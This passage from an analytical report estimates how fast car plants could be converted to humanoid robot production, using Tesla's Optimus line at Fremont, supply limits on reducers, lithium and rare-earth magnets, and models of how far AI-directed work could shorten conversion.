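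These problems show that Tesla installed its line before it had finalized the design. In *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, an article on the October results, 易 (2026) reports that most of the robot's electromechanical design is settled but the hand is not. Tesla said in its update that the first robots were good enough in quality for volume production, but that both the hardware and the manufacturing process still needed changes. According to Lambert, the robots it makes now are not the version it plans to sell, which must first pass stricter durability and reliability tests.

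Overlapping these steps was probably sensible, because it let Tesla start the line early and find faults that only production would reveal. But if the hand changes a lot, Tesla will have to replace some of its new tools and repeat some of the trial builds. The part of the plant that makes and fits hands may in effect need converting twice. Ford had similar trouble at Willow Run, where the government kept changing the bomber after Ford had built the line.

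New parts add to the delay. On the July earnings call, Tesla (2026) told investors that Optimus would be its hardest product yet to scale. When Tesla started making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers. For Optimus, Musk said, "there is no supply chain", so Tesla has had to develop suppliers or make the parts itself. He therefore expected the flat early part of the S-curve to be long. He somewhat overstated the problem, since the robot industry already makes motors, gears and sensors. But a supplier that makes a similar gear still has to make new tools and pass new tests before it can deliver the one Tesla designed.

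A lack of money probably isn't holding Tesla back. Musk said in July that he had asked his staff to invest as fast as they could without being too wasteful. Tesla then expected to invest more than $25 billion across all its businesses in 2026. By October, 易 reports, it had lowered this to about $20 billion. Tesla may have found that it couldn't usefully spend the money as quickly as planned.

Tesla also has little reason yet to make more robots than it can use. Most of its robots stay in the company for testing, training and data collection, and the few that work in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*, Tesla lacks training data, so it needs 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. Building them would take 20 to 40 weeks at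 500 robots a week, or 10 to 20 weeks at 1,000 a week. After that, a large output would make sense only if the robots could do useful work.

### Fremont as a test of the estimates

Fremont gives a rough test of the rules for turning car output into robot output. In 2025, Tesla gave the capacity of the Model S and Model X line as 100,000 cars a year. The cars weigh about 2,100 kilograms each. Todd's rule assumes 80-kilogram robots and a conversion efficiency of 50%, so the line's robot output would be

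100,000 × 2,100 × 0.5 ÷ 80 = 1.3 million a year.

Under the floor-area rule, a plant makes about 0.1 cars or 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year. A line that makes 100,000 cars a year would take up about 1 million square feet, enough to build 90,000 robots a year.

| | Robots a week | Robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's rule | 25,000 | 1.3 million |
| Tesla's design goal | about 20,000 | 1 million |
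| Floor-area rule | 1,700 | 90,000 |
| Reported target for the end of 2026 | over 1,000 | over 52,000 |
| August 2026, if "several hundred" means 400 | 400 | 21,000 |

Tesla's goal is three quarters of what Todd's rule predicts and 11 times what the floor-area rule predicts. It implies a conversion efficiency of 38% if each robot weighs 80 kilograms, or 33% if it weighs 70 kilograms, the figure Musk gave on the July call. Tesla's engineers, who know the robot and the building, evidently think a car line can produce many more robots than cars. This somewhat supports Todd's approach, though Tesla also has a financial interest in ambitious targets.

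The August rate was less than 2% of what Todd's rule predicts and about 25% of what the floor-area rule predicts. Neither comparison is very informative yet, because Tesla had barely started the line and was still changing the product. Still, 400 robots a week is a lot for this industry. At that rate Tesla would make about 5,000 a quarter, while humanoid makers worldwide shipped about 16,000 in the third quarter. The shipment count may leave out most of Tesla's robots, because they stay inside the company.

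The floor-area rule will be the easier of the two to disprove. If Tesla reaches 2,000 robots a week, a tenth of its goal, it will have exceeded the rule's prediction. But the Model S and Model X are large cars that Tesla made on a slow line, so they may have used more floor space per car than average. If they used twice as much, the rule would predict 180,000 robots a year, or about 3,500 a week. Todd's rule would gain strong support only if Tesla came close to its full goal.

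Reaching that goal by the end of 2027 looks unlikely. If Tesla makes 1,000 robots a week at the end of 2026, it would have to increase output 20-fold in a year, doubling it every 2.8 months. American production of heavy bombers grew about eightfold in its best year of the war. A single plant can grow faster than a whole industry, but Tesla has fallen behind its own schedule before. It built its first Model 3 cars in July 2017, and Musk expected it to make 5,000 a week by the end of that year. Tesla didn't reach that rate until the end of June 2018, even though the Model 3 had far more existing suppliers than Optimus. Musk also predicted that Tesla would make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, which it probably didn't.

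Even on Musk's schedule, removing the car line and installing the new one would take less than a third of the total time. Tesla would reach volume production 17 to 20 months after building the last Model S and Model X, and 20 to 23 months after the January announcement. During the war, American carmakers took about 23 months on average to convert an engine factory and bring it to full production. The similarity may be a coincidence, but in both cases the companies had to learn to make an unfamiliar product with fine tolerances.

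In forecasting the lag, the time a plant takes to reach full output matters much more than the time it takes to make its first robot. Suppose removal and installation take 6 months, and output then rises steadily to 1 million robots a year over the next 12. The plant would make 500,000 robots in the first 18 months. If the rise took 24 months instead, it would make only 250,000 in that time. Cutting removal and installation from 6 months to 4 would help less, adding about 90,000 robots to the 250,000.

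### The Texas plant and later conversions

Tesla is also building a robot factory on a new site next to its car plant near Austin, Texas. Construction began at the end of March 2026, according to Zhou (2026), in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*. By 20 September the main steel frame was mostly complete, and crews were pouring concrete on several floors. By then Tesla was already building hundreds of robots a week at Fremont, where it had still been making cars in early May. This speed is the advantage of converting an existing plant in a country where construction is slow.

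Tesla designed the Texas plant to make 10 million robots a year in the long term. The plant will make a later version, Optimus 4, and Tesla plans to make more of the parts itself, probably including many of the circuit boards. When an analyst asked in July when Optimus 4 would go into production, Musk didn't give a date. If the plant takes two years, production would start in spring 2028. Tesla built the neighbouring car factory slightly faster, starting construction in the summer of 2020 and delivering the first cars to customers in April 2022.

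By then Tesla should have learned a lot at Fremont. If it has solved the problems with the hands and gears, the Texas plant could start with a finished design, tested tools and experienced suppliers. A company that needs two years to perfect its robot loses little time by constructing a new plant during those two years. In that case, the converted plant is mainly useful for learning early, and the new plant makes most of the robots.

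For the same reason, later conversions would probably be faster than Fremont's. Tesla has to develop its first mass-produced humanoid, the production process and many of the suppliers at once. A company that converted a tenth plant to the same robot could copy nearly everything. With the Model 3, for example, Tesla took almost a year at Fremont to go from the first cars to 5,000 a week. In Shanghai, where it copied the car and much of the process, it reported that it could build more than 3,000 a week within about three months of the first trial cars, not counting battery packs.

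One company's project also can't show what would happen if hundreds of plants converted at once. Tesla acts as its own general contractor on most of its construction, moved experienced people from its other car lines and had many equipment makers to choose from. In a mass conversion, companies would compete for the same grinding machines, mould makers and engineers who know how to start a robot line. The first few plants to copy Fremont would probably reach volume production faster than Fremont did. Later ones might take longer, unless the makers of factory equipment had expanded by then.

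## Which parts would run out, and whether suppliers could follow

A company that tried to build millions of robots would probably run short of reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints, before any other part. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Building 200 million a year, the low end of "hundreds of millions", would take about 400 times as many. Suppliers would therefore limit production long before car plants ran out of space.

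### How many robots the present supply would allow

For each part, Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output by the number in a typical humanoid. The result is the component ceiling, the number of robots a year that the whole present supply of that part would allow. For example, factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid they assume has six, so the ceiling is

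3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

In this table, the last column divides 200 million by each ceiling.

| Part | Component ceiling (humanoids a year) | Growth needed for 200 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 400-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 400-fold |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 | 200-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 160-fold |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 160-fold |
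| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 133-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 53-fold |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 44-fold |

Making a billion humanoids a year would require five times as much growth, which means raising world output of planetary reducers to 2,000 times its present level.

Denain and Rivière call other parts plentiful, but they have much lower robot production in mind. Factories make about 31 billion tiny motion and pressure sensors, tens of billions of bearings and 30 million tonnes of wiring a year. If each robot used 5 kilograms of wiring, 200 million robots would need only about 3% of the total. But if each had 100 bearings, they would need 20 billion, which could be a large share of world output.

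The ceilings are too high in one respect, because they assume that robots get the entire supply. For some parts, much of the supply may also be the wrong size. MarketPublishers, a seller of market research, estimates in *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* that companies made only about 15,700 roller screws for humanoids in 2025, enough for about 1,600 robots if each needs ten.

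The estimates of world output are also uncertain. Denain and Rivière's figures for the three types of reducer add up to about 17 million a year. Factories installed about 600,000 industrial robots in 2025. At six reducers each, those robots would need 3.6 million, so either most precision reducers go into other machines or the total is too high. For sensors, screws and motors, Denain and Rivière think their figures are more likely to be too low, because manufacturers publish little about their output.

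The supply limit on cycloidal reducers is the easiest to avoid. According to Power Transmission Engineering's *Interact Analysis examines market outlook for gearboxes and geared motors*, most humanoids use strain wave and planetary gears, and only a few models use cycloidal reducers, mainly in the waist, hips and knees.

Humanoid production is still far below all of these limits. The 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 used about 3% of the world's supply of planetary reducers, at six each. Four-legged robots used about 11%, at four each. This helps explain why Alden says in *The robot boom has a magnet problem* that reducers don't hold back Western robot makers. Reducers could be easy to buy for 50,000 robots a year but very scarce for 5 million.

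If demand surged, Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year. If that took three years, output would grow 2.2- to 3.1-fold each year. At the same pace, 400-fold growth would take between five and eight years. It could take longer if growth slowed as output rose, as it did in American aircraft production during the Second World War.

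### Designs that need more or fewer precise parts

The number of reducers in a robot depends heavily on its hands. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has fairly simple hands and about 22 reducers. If many companies built hands as complex as those of Tesla's Optimus, with roughly 50 actuators each, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Tripling it would add 44 reducers, and if all 44 were strain wave gears, the world's 12 million a year would be enough for only about 210,000 robots. Finger gears are also much smaller than those for other joints, so existing suppliers may not have the right equipment to make them.

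Robot makers can avoid some of this by putting the motors in the forearm, where there is more room, and moving the fingers with cords that work like tendons. humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) shows this arrangement in its overview of a typical humanoid. For many jobs, a robot doesn't need fingers. Denain and Rivière point out that Physical Intelligence, which develops robot control software, has achieved high-precision tasks with only simple grippers.

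Legs can also use simpler gears. In humanoid.guide's overview, the arms have strain wave gears with ratios of 50:1 to 160:1, while the legs have ratios of only 5:1 to 10:1. Low-ratio gears are easier to make and withstand impacts better, but the motor has to produce more torque. To move the same joint, it needs ten times as much torque with a 10:1 reducer as with a 100:1 reducer. Alden reports that many Chinese humanoids use this design, which saves on expensive precision reducers but needs larger magnets.

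Better software could make some loose gears acceptable. If a camera shows that the hand is a millimetre too far to the left, the software can correct the movement. A robot that learned to do this well might need precise gears in only a few joints. But software can't stop a badly made gear from wearing out, and durability is one of the main reasons manufacturers grind gears so carefully.

### Why converting assembly plants isn't enough

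If makers of planetary reducers didn't expand, converting all the world's car plants would yield only 500,000 humanoids a year. A single factory the size of Tesla's in Texas could assemble that many, at Denain and Rivière's estimate of 0.09 humanoids per square foot. Tesla's goal of 1 million robots a year at Fremont would take twice the world's output of planetary reducers if Optimus used as many as Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid. Even if reducer output grew 30-fold, enough for 15 million robots a year, assembling them at that density would take less than a fifth of the world's car factory space.

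Carmakers buy half to two thirds of a car's value from other companies, judging by how far car sales exceed the industry's own value added. A carmaker that switched to robots could keep buying some of the same parts, such as wiring, bearings and cameras. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* finds that many important humanoid parts overlap with the supply chain for electric cars. But cars contain few precision reducers, so stopping car production would free almost none for robots.

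Officials expected Fremont's switch to robots to require different suppliers, according to humanoid.guide's *Tesla Fremont to End Model S and X*. These have been hard to find, and Lambert reports that some can't maintain quality at higher volumes. At a forum in August 2026, an executive at the Chinese robot company Yifei said that robot makers often have to develop some parts themselves because those on the market don't perform well enough (Science and Technology Daily, 2026).

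Suppliers have had good reasons not to build factories just for robots. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told the US government that robot orders are rarely large enough to support a separate business, so nearly all suppliers also serve industries such as cars and aerospace. Because robot orders are small and each robot company uses its own combination of parts, a supplier would probably serve a larger industry first if demand there rose. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* finds that suppliers of many of the most important and expensive parts are only starting to prepare for large-scale production.

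Large, guaranteed orders would solve this problem, but suppliers would still need time to build factories and buy machines, and the makers of those machines would need to expand too. If each company waited for firm orders before expanding, the delays would add up. A government or a very rich buyer could shorten the delays by ordering the machines before the robot designs were finished, at the risk of buying the wrong machines.

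### How companies make reducers and roller screws

A strain wave gear has only three main parts, but one of them, the toothed cup, bends whenever the joint moves. Each turn of the oval plug inside the cup pushes every point on the rim outward twice. At 3,000 turns a minute, the cup would bend more than 9 billion times in the 26,000 hours that Todd expects a robot to work. Joints don't move constantly at full speed, but the cup may still have to survive a billion bends, and a small scratch or flaw in the steel can grow into a crack.

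To make the cup, a factory typically turns steel on a lathe until the wall is very thin, hardens it by heat treatment and cuts tiny teeth around the rim. A gear with a ratio of 100 to 1 needs a cup with 200 teeth. In *Humanoid Robots are Moving Fast*, the German machine-tool maker EMAG lists the cup, the outer ring, planetary gears, cycloidal parts and roller screws among the parts that need tight tolerances.

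Roller screws need careful grinding. EMAG's *Machining of Screw Shafts for Planetary Roller Screws* describes starting with hardened steel and shaping the shaft on a high-precision grinding machine. Hardening slightly distorts steel, so grinding it afterwards gives a more accurate thread. The rollers also have to match closely, because one that is a few micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) too large carries more than its share of the load and wears out early. Junker, which also makes grinding machines, offers some accurate to about a micrometre, according to MTDCNC's *Junker grinding and threading technologies power precision motion in humanoid robotics*.

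A steel shaft 100 millimetres long grows by about a micrometre for each degree it warms, which is enough to matter at this precision. The workshop therefore needs a steady temperature, and inspectors have to let parts cool before measuring them. The grinding wheel wears down as it works and can weaken the steel's surface by overheating it. Skilled workers called setters choose the speeds, the coolant and the wheel, and adjust the machine as its results drift.

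Still, none of this is as hard as making computer chips. Denain and Rivière note that reducers need tolerances of micrometres, while chips need nanometres, and that reducer factories don't need clean rooms. Many more companies could therefore learn to make reducers.

The number of grinding machines may be a bigger obstacle. Building 200 million humanoids a year, with 22 reducers each, would take 4.4 billion reducers. If each reducer took ten minutes of grinding and each machine ran for 6,000 hours a year, manufacturers would need about 120,000 machines. Machine makers would have to expand to supply them, and would compete with robot makers for some of the same parts, because grinding machines also contain precision screws, bearings and spindles. Machine tools were also scarce when American aircraft factories expanded during the war.

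Much of this equipment comes from Japan and Germany. Fanuc and Mitsubishi of Japan and Siemens of Germany together hold 69% of China's market for computer control of machine tools, according to a US congressional commission cited by The Body Problem, a robotics newsletter. China also has some leverage. In October 2025 it announced export controls covering synthetic diamond powder and grinding wheels, according to Asiatopro, a Japanese site on rare earths. It has since suspended them.

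Money probably wouldn't be the limit. The Chinese reducer maker Leaderdrive has budgeted 1.4 billion yuan for a factory that would make 1 million strain wave gears and 200,000 actuators a year, according to an article on China's reducer industry, 虎嗅网's *宇树自研减速器，绿的谐波开始准备“Plan B”* (2026). That is at most 1,400 yuan, or about $210, per gear of annual capacity. At that rate, capacity for 4.4 billion reducers a year would cost about $900 billion, less than a third of the world's annual spending on cars. Larger factories would probably cost less per gear.

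### How fast suppliers are growing

Nearly all robot makers used to buy their precision reducers from two Japanese companies, Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, according to Michael's *24 Fun Facts about Industrial Robotics*. CSET puts Harmonic Drive's share of the market for its type of gear at 80%. But Chinese companies are catching up. *The Body Problem* reports that Leaderdrive's share of the Chinese market has roughly tripled since 2018 and may now be larger than Harmonic Drive's there.

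Laifual, another Chinese company, shipped 239,500 strain wave gears in the first half of 2026, 112% more than a year earlier. Over the same period, its average cost per gear fell from 482 yuan to 351 yuan (about $52). That is about 25% for each doubling of output, compared with the 20% Todd assumes for whole robots. Part of the fall may come from a shift to smaller gears, whose share of shipments doubled to 11%. By the end of July, Laifual had orders for more than 400,000 gears. Its factories were running at 95% of capacity, and it was still expanding.

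Leaderdrive, by contrast, has delayed its planned factory from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028, even though its revenue rose 39% in the first half of the year. At 12 strain wave gears per robot, the factory would make enough for about 83,000 humanoids a year. 虎嗅网 suggests that while robot designs keep changing, being able to switch quickly between dozens of models matters more than capacity. Customers might also stop buying. Unitree, one of China's largest humanoid makers, is developing its own reducers, and another Leaderdrive customer switched from building robots to buying them, then went back to building some itself.

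This delay suggests that current growth is a poor guide to how fast reducer makers could expand if they were sure of demand. It also shows why robot makers may need to settle their designs before suppliers expand. China has taken a small step towards common designs by revising its national standards for strain wave gears for the first time in more than 30 years, according to Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026). The new standards take effect in April 2027.

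Some investors doubt that Chinese companies can make precision gears as cheap and plentiful as they made solar panels. Coral Capital's *If The US Wants Robots, They Need Japan* (2026) argues that making precision gears depends mainly on know-how that companies have built up over decades. Coral Capital expects customers to keep paying more for Japanese gears where a failure would have serious consequences. That may be true for surgical robots, but warehouse robots could use cheaper gears that are replaced more often. Leaderdrive's rapid gains also suggest that newcomers can acquire much of this know-how in years instead of decades.

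Car-parts companies may be better placed than carmakers to speed up robot production. Schaeffler, a German bearing maker, plans to mass-produce strain wave gears for humanoids from 2027. It presses the metal into shape, so steps that take minutes by machining take seconds. According to Schaeffler's figures in The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026), the process cuts manufacturing costs by more than 25% and material use by more than 75%. The company has supplied more than 2 million gears made this way over the past ten years, drawing on its work for the car industry.

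This could greatly reduce the need for machining. A press that formed a part every ten seconds for 6,000 hours a year would make more than 2 million parts, so about 1,100 presses could form the cups for 200 million robots. But the gears have other parts, and workers still have to assemble and test them. Schaeffler has finished its own tests and says the gears perform about as well as machined ones, but it hasn't announced how many it will make. In the past it has averaged about 200,000 a year, enough for only 17,000 humanoids.

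Assembly also needs improvement. The head of Schaeffler's China business told the August forum that a robot joint still needs dozens of bolts. A robot with 30 joints and 24 bolts in each would have 720 bolts in its joints. Joint makers can probably redesign the joints to use fewer bolts more easily than they can learn to grind gears.

Other car-parts companies, including Hyundai Mobis in South Korea and Tuopu and Sanhua in China, are moving into robot actuators. If they succeed, the most useful plants to convert may be those that make transmissions, bearings and steering systems, because they already have lathes, furnaces, gear-cutting machines, grinders and people who know how to use them.

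Car gear production suggests how much such conversions could add. About 83 million of the roughly 96 million vehicles made in 2025 had a petrol or diesel engine. If each had 15 transmission gears, the industry made about 1.2 billion gears. A planetary reducer needs at least five gears, so a humanoid with six reducers needs at least 30. If transmission plants could make as many robot gears as car gears, they could supply up to about 41 million humanoids a year, or roughly 80 times the present ceiling.

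In practice they would make fewer at first. Robot gears are smaller and often more precise, so the plants would need new tools and some new machines. But even if their existing equipment covered only a tenth of the job, as Ford's did for wartime aircraft engines, they could supply about eight times the present ceiling. More of these machines should also become idle as drivers switch to electric cars, whose transmissions have far fewer gears. The machines would be less useful for making strain wave gears and roller screws, so robot makers might choose designs with more planetary gears.

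### Batteries and lithium

Building a billion robots a year would probably take between one and two times the world's current lithium production, not ten times, as in a claim Todd has mentioned. CSET puts the typical humanoid battery at 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours, so a billion robots would need 2 billion to 4 billion kilowatt-hours. According to Denain and Rivière, the world already makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year.

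A calculation by weight gives a similar result. The world produced 290,000 tonnes of lithium in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS), and batteries used 88% of lithium, according to USGS figures reproduced by TrueSource Metals. Dividing the amount used in batteries by battery output gives about 0.13 kilograms of lithium per kilowatt-hour, so a billion robots with 2-kilowatt-hour batteries would need about 255,000 tonnes. They would need ten times that year's production only if each robot had a battery of about 23 kilowatt-hours, more than a third the size of an electric car's.

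The tenfold claim may come from a calculation for a different number of robots. In S&P Global (2026), the head of the research firm Adamas Intelligence estimates that building 10 billion robots by 2040 would take more than ten times current annual lithium production. That is about 0.29 kilograms per robot, close to the estimate above. A billion robots would need a tenth as much lithium.

Robots might need more than one battery, though. A robot that draws 0.3 kilowatts around the clock would drain a 2-kilowatt-hour battery about 1,300 times a year. If each battery lasted 2,000 charges, the robot would need two in three years. Even if each robot needed two 4-kilowatt-hour batteries, supplying 200 million robots a year would take about 70% of current lithium production.

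Converting car plants would also free up many batteries. The roughly 13.7 million fully electric cars sold in 2025 had enough battery capacity for 200 million to 400 million humanoids, assuming 60 kilowatt-hours per car. Lithium production rose by about 31% in 2025, although USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) reports that low prices led some producers to cut output or postpone projects. S&P Global found that mines that opened between 2020 and 2024 had taken an average of 17.9 years to develop. But producers can expand existing mines sooner, so lithium is unlikely to be the first limit on robot production.

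### Magnets and export controls

Magnets are a more serious problem. Most robot motors use strong magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium and a similar metal, praseodymium, make up more than a quarter of each magnet. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, which are much scarcer, help the magnet withstand heat. All four are rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are hard to separate from one another.

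Alden cites estimates of 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnets per humanoid, and Argus, which reports on commodity markets, gives 3.5 to 4 kilograms. Alden calculates that 10 million robots a year would use about a tenth of the world's neodymium and praseodymium and 12% of its dysprosium and terbium. Scaling up those figures gives the following shares of present world output:

| Material | 200 million robots a year | 1 billion robots a year |
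|---|---|---|
| Lithium, for one battery of 2–4 kWh | 18–35% | 90–180% |
| Neodymium and praseodymium | 210% | 1,060% |
| Dysprosium and terbium | 240% | 1,200% |

So the tenfold figure is roughly right for magnets. The amounts of dysprosium and terbium are less certain, because robot makers don't publish which grades of magnet they use. Alden's estimate could change by up to 50% if the magnets had to withstand slightly more or less heat.

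Converting electric car plants wouldn't free nearly enough magnets. According to Alden, the electric cars sold in 2025 contained about 30 million kilograms of them. At 2 to 4.5 kilograms per robot, that is enough for only 7 million to 15 million humanoids. On average, an electric car contains less magnet material than a single robot, although its battery is large enough for 15 or more robots.

Supply would have to grow much faster than in the past to make up the difference. IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* reports that demand for these four metals has doubled since 2015 and will rise by another third by 2030 under today's policies. For 200 million robots a year, total output would have to at least triple if other industries kept their present share. S&P Global reports that the price of neodymium and praseodymium oxide doubled between July 2025 and February 2026.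 Buyers preparing for robots may be part of the reason.

Robot makers could use fewer of these magnets. Motors with ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, are about 30% heavier for the same torque, but Alden thinks they would work for most joints outside the hands. Higher gear ratios would also allow smaller magnets, but they require the precise reducers that low-ratio designs avoid, so robot makers would have to balance the shortage of magnets against the shortage of reducers. Ferrite is probably the better option in the legs, where a little extra weight matters less than in a finger.

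Outside China, access is a more immediate problem than world supply. According to the IEA, China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and made 94% of the permanent magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply, and some carmakers had to slow production or temporarily close plants. According to Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, Elon Musk said on an earnings call that April that the controls were limiting production of Optimus.

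In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which would also have covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. It suspended them a month later after a summit with the United States. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The April 2025 controls have remained in force (Asiatopro). China has also added narrower restrictions. In January 2026 it tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses. In June it imposed controls on ten American companies, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*.

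Other countries are slowly building their own supply of magnets. Existing plants outside China, including their planned expansions, would meet less than a fifth of demand there in 2035. The IEA estimates that meeting all of it would take about $60 billion of investment over the next decade. That is little compared with the likely value of a robot industry, but money wouldn't remove every delay. Few companies outside China make the equipment for refining rare earths and producing magnets, and buyers often wait several years for it. An American carmaker could convert an assembly plant in less than a year and still depend on China for most of the magnets in its robots.

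## What AI direction would speed up

Forecasters who expect a fast changeover think AI would manage it much better than people could, making it 2 to 10 times faster than past changeovers. For a single plant, a speedup of two or three times is easier to defend. AI could plan very quickly, but machining the tooling, delivering it and testing robot joints for wear would still take months. Larger gains would require AI to shorten those physical steps too.

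### People as hands for AI

In AI-directed labour, people do physical work while an AI instructs them step by step. In the interview with Patel, Shulman argued that even in an advanced factory, workers spend most of their time looking at things or deciding what to change, not moving their hands. If AI did the looking and deciding, someone with no training could do a skilled job. The worker would wear a smartphone on a headset, and the AI would watch through the phone's camera and explain each movement. Billions of smartphones already exist, so the hardware would be easy to find.

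Shulman compared the average world income of about $10,000 with the more than $100,000 that skilled workers earn in rich countries. He thought AI coaching could close much of this gap and make typical workers 5 to 10 times as productive. He also supposed that hand movements make up about a tenth of the work people do now. If office workers moved into physical jobs and AI kept everyone's hands busy, a rich country could have about ten times as much manual labour. These workers would build the first waves of robots, which would then replace them.

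Shulman acknowledged that his 5- to 10-fold figure leaves out the delay in building new tools for the workers. This is a serious omission for a plant conversion, because making and installing tools takes much of the time. The income gap also partly reflects better machines, roads and power supplies, which a headset can't provide.

The share of the day that workers spend on hands-on work varies widely between jobs. A study in the *Maintenance Planning and Scheduling Handbook* found that maintenance workers spent only 35% of the day on it, or about three and a half hours. The rest included travel, breaks, and waiting for materials or instructions. If better scheduling eliminated all of that other time, the same people could do 2.9 times as much hands-on work.

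Assembly lines leave much less slack. The Association for Manufacturing Excellence reports that NUMMI, the General Motors and Toyota joint venture that made cars at Fremont before Tesla took over the plant, made a car every 60 seconds and that each worker's tasks had to fit into that time. An AI coach could teach a newcomer the movements, but it couldn't save an experienced worker much time. Shulman's description therefore fits converting plants better than routine production, because people who install and debug machines work much like a maintenance crew.

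### The grounds for the estimates

Forethought estimates that AI-directed labour could raise total physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three factors:

| Factor | Rise in output | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2x | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3x | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
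| More manual workers | about 2x | Office workers switch to physical jobs |
| Total | about 10x | The exact product is 12 |

The figure for workers comes from studies of how much output varies between people. In one study, mostly of manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. At that rate, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 700, would produce 1.6 times the average, and another study implies 1.9 times. Forethought assumes that AI could make nearly everyone about as productive as such a worker. The gain could be larger if the best workers are further above the rest than a normal distribution implies.

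Forethought assumed that AI would bring firms only to two standard deviations above the average, because it couldn't improve their equipment as quickly as their management. Studies suggest that firms at that level are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. NUMMI's record suggests that a factor of three is too high for a typical plant. Its Fremont plant had been one of General Motors' worst before closing in 1982. Under the joint venture, the plant made almost twice as many vehicles with the same labour force, according to *Faster, Better, Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing*. Most plants would have less room to improve, although a superintelligence might run them better than Toyota could. The doubling of manual workers' productivity is a guess, and Forethought calls the whole analysis a rough research note.

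Even if the tenfold figure is right, conversion wouldn't necessarily be ten times faster, because output also depends on machines and materials. Extra workers would help a lot in an assembly hall that runs one shift a day, because they could staff two more. They would help less in steel mills and chemical plants, which already run day and night. A year has 8,760 hours, so if a gear-grinding machine already runs for 6,000 of them, better direction could raise its output by at most 46%, unless AI also found a faster way to grind.

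Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the growth of robot production 2 to 10 times faster than past growth. Part of this speedup would come only after companies had made a lot of robots, which could then build new factories around the clock.

*AI 2027* assumes that a million superintelligences could make conversion about five times faster than in the Second World War, though it describes this estimate as "very uncertain". In the scenario, AI instructs people through smartphones and through augmented-reality (AR) glasses that overlay instructions on what the wearer sees.

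In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander describes a smaller speedup. He says the scenario's reasoning is that if bureaucrats in the 1940s could convert industry in three years, superintelligence could do it in one. A fivefold speedup would cut three years to about seven months. Alexander is sceptical even of one year, but says he has only "vague heuristics" to set against the other forecasters' research. Neither he nor *AI 2027* estimates the speedup by working through the steps of a conversion.

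### Thinking time and physical time

Faster thinking would shorten some steps of a conversion much more than others:

| Step | Main limit | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the robot and its tools | thought | compare thousands of designs in simulation |
| Planning the line and programming its machines | thought | write and test programs before the machines arrive |
| Matching suppliers to parts | thought | approach every possible supplier at once |
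| Finding the causes of faults | mostly thought | search all the plant's sensor records |
| Machining moulds and tools | physical time | choose faster cutting paths |
| Delivery | physical time | order earlier and find closer suppliers |
| Installation | physical time | coordinate larger crews |
| Durability tests | physical time | plan more tests in parallel |
| Learning from failures in use | physical time | analyse each failure as soon as it happens |

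Let *f* be the share of the total time that thought limits, and *k* the number of times faster AI does that part. If the steps follow one another and the physical ones take as long as before, the whole conversion goes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

Suppose that thinking takes up 60% of a 20-month conversion and that AI does it ten times faster. The 12 months of thinking shrink to 1.2, but the other 8 months remain. The conversion then takes 9.2 months, which is 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did all the thinking instantly, the conversion would go only 2.5 times faster.

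| Share limited by thought (*f*) | AI thinks 2x faster | AI thinks 10x faster | AI thinks instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

A fivefold speedup therefore needs an *f* of at least 0.8, and with a *k* of 10 it needs 0.89. The threefold speedup that Alexander describes needs 0.74 with the same *k*. These shares are illustrative and don't come from any real conversion.

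*k* can be large without superintelligence. An AI only as good as a competent engineer would be about four times as fast because it could work around the clock. A company could also divide the work among many copies, but some thinking is hard to divide because one decision depends on another.

BMW's plans for new factories are close to a real example of the formula. According to EVMagz's *BMW Partners with Nvidia to Accelerate Factory Planning for Electric Vehicle Shift*, BMW executive Milan Nedeljkovic said that cutting the planning of a new plant from 24 months to 12 could reduce the total time from three years to two. Here *f* is two thirds, *k* is 2 and the speedup is 1.5. Even if planning took no time, construction would still take a year, so the speedup could not exceed three.

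The formula overstates the speedup when thinking and physical work already happen at the same time. If engineers plan the assembly stations while a toolmaker cuts the moulds, faster planning saves no time unless the moulds also arrive sooner.

### What present tools have achieved

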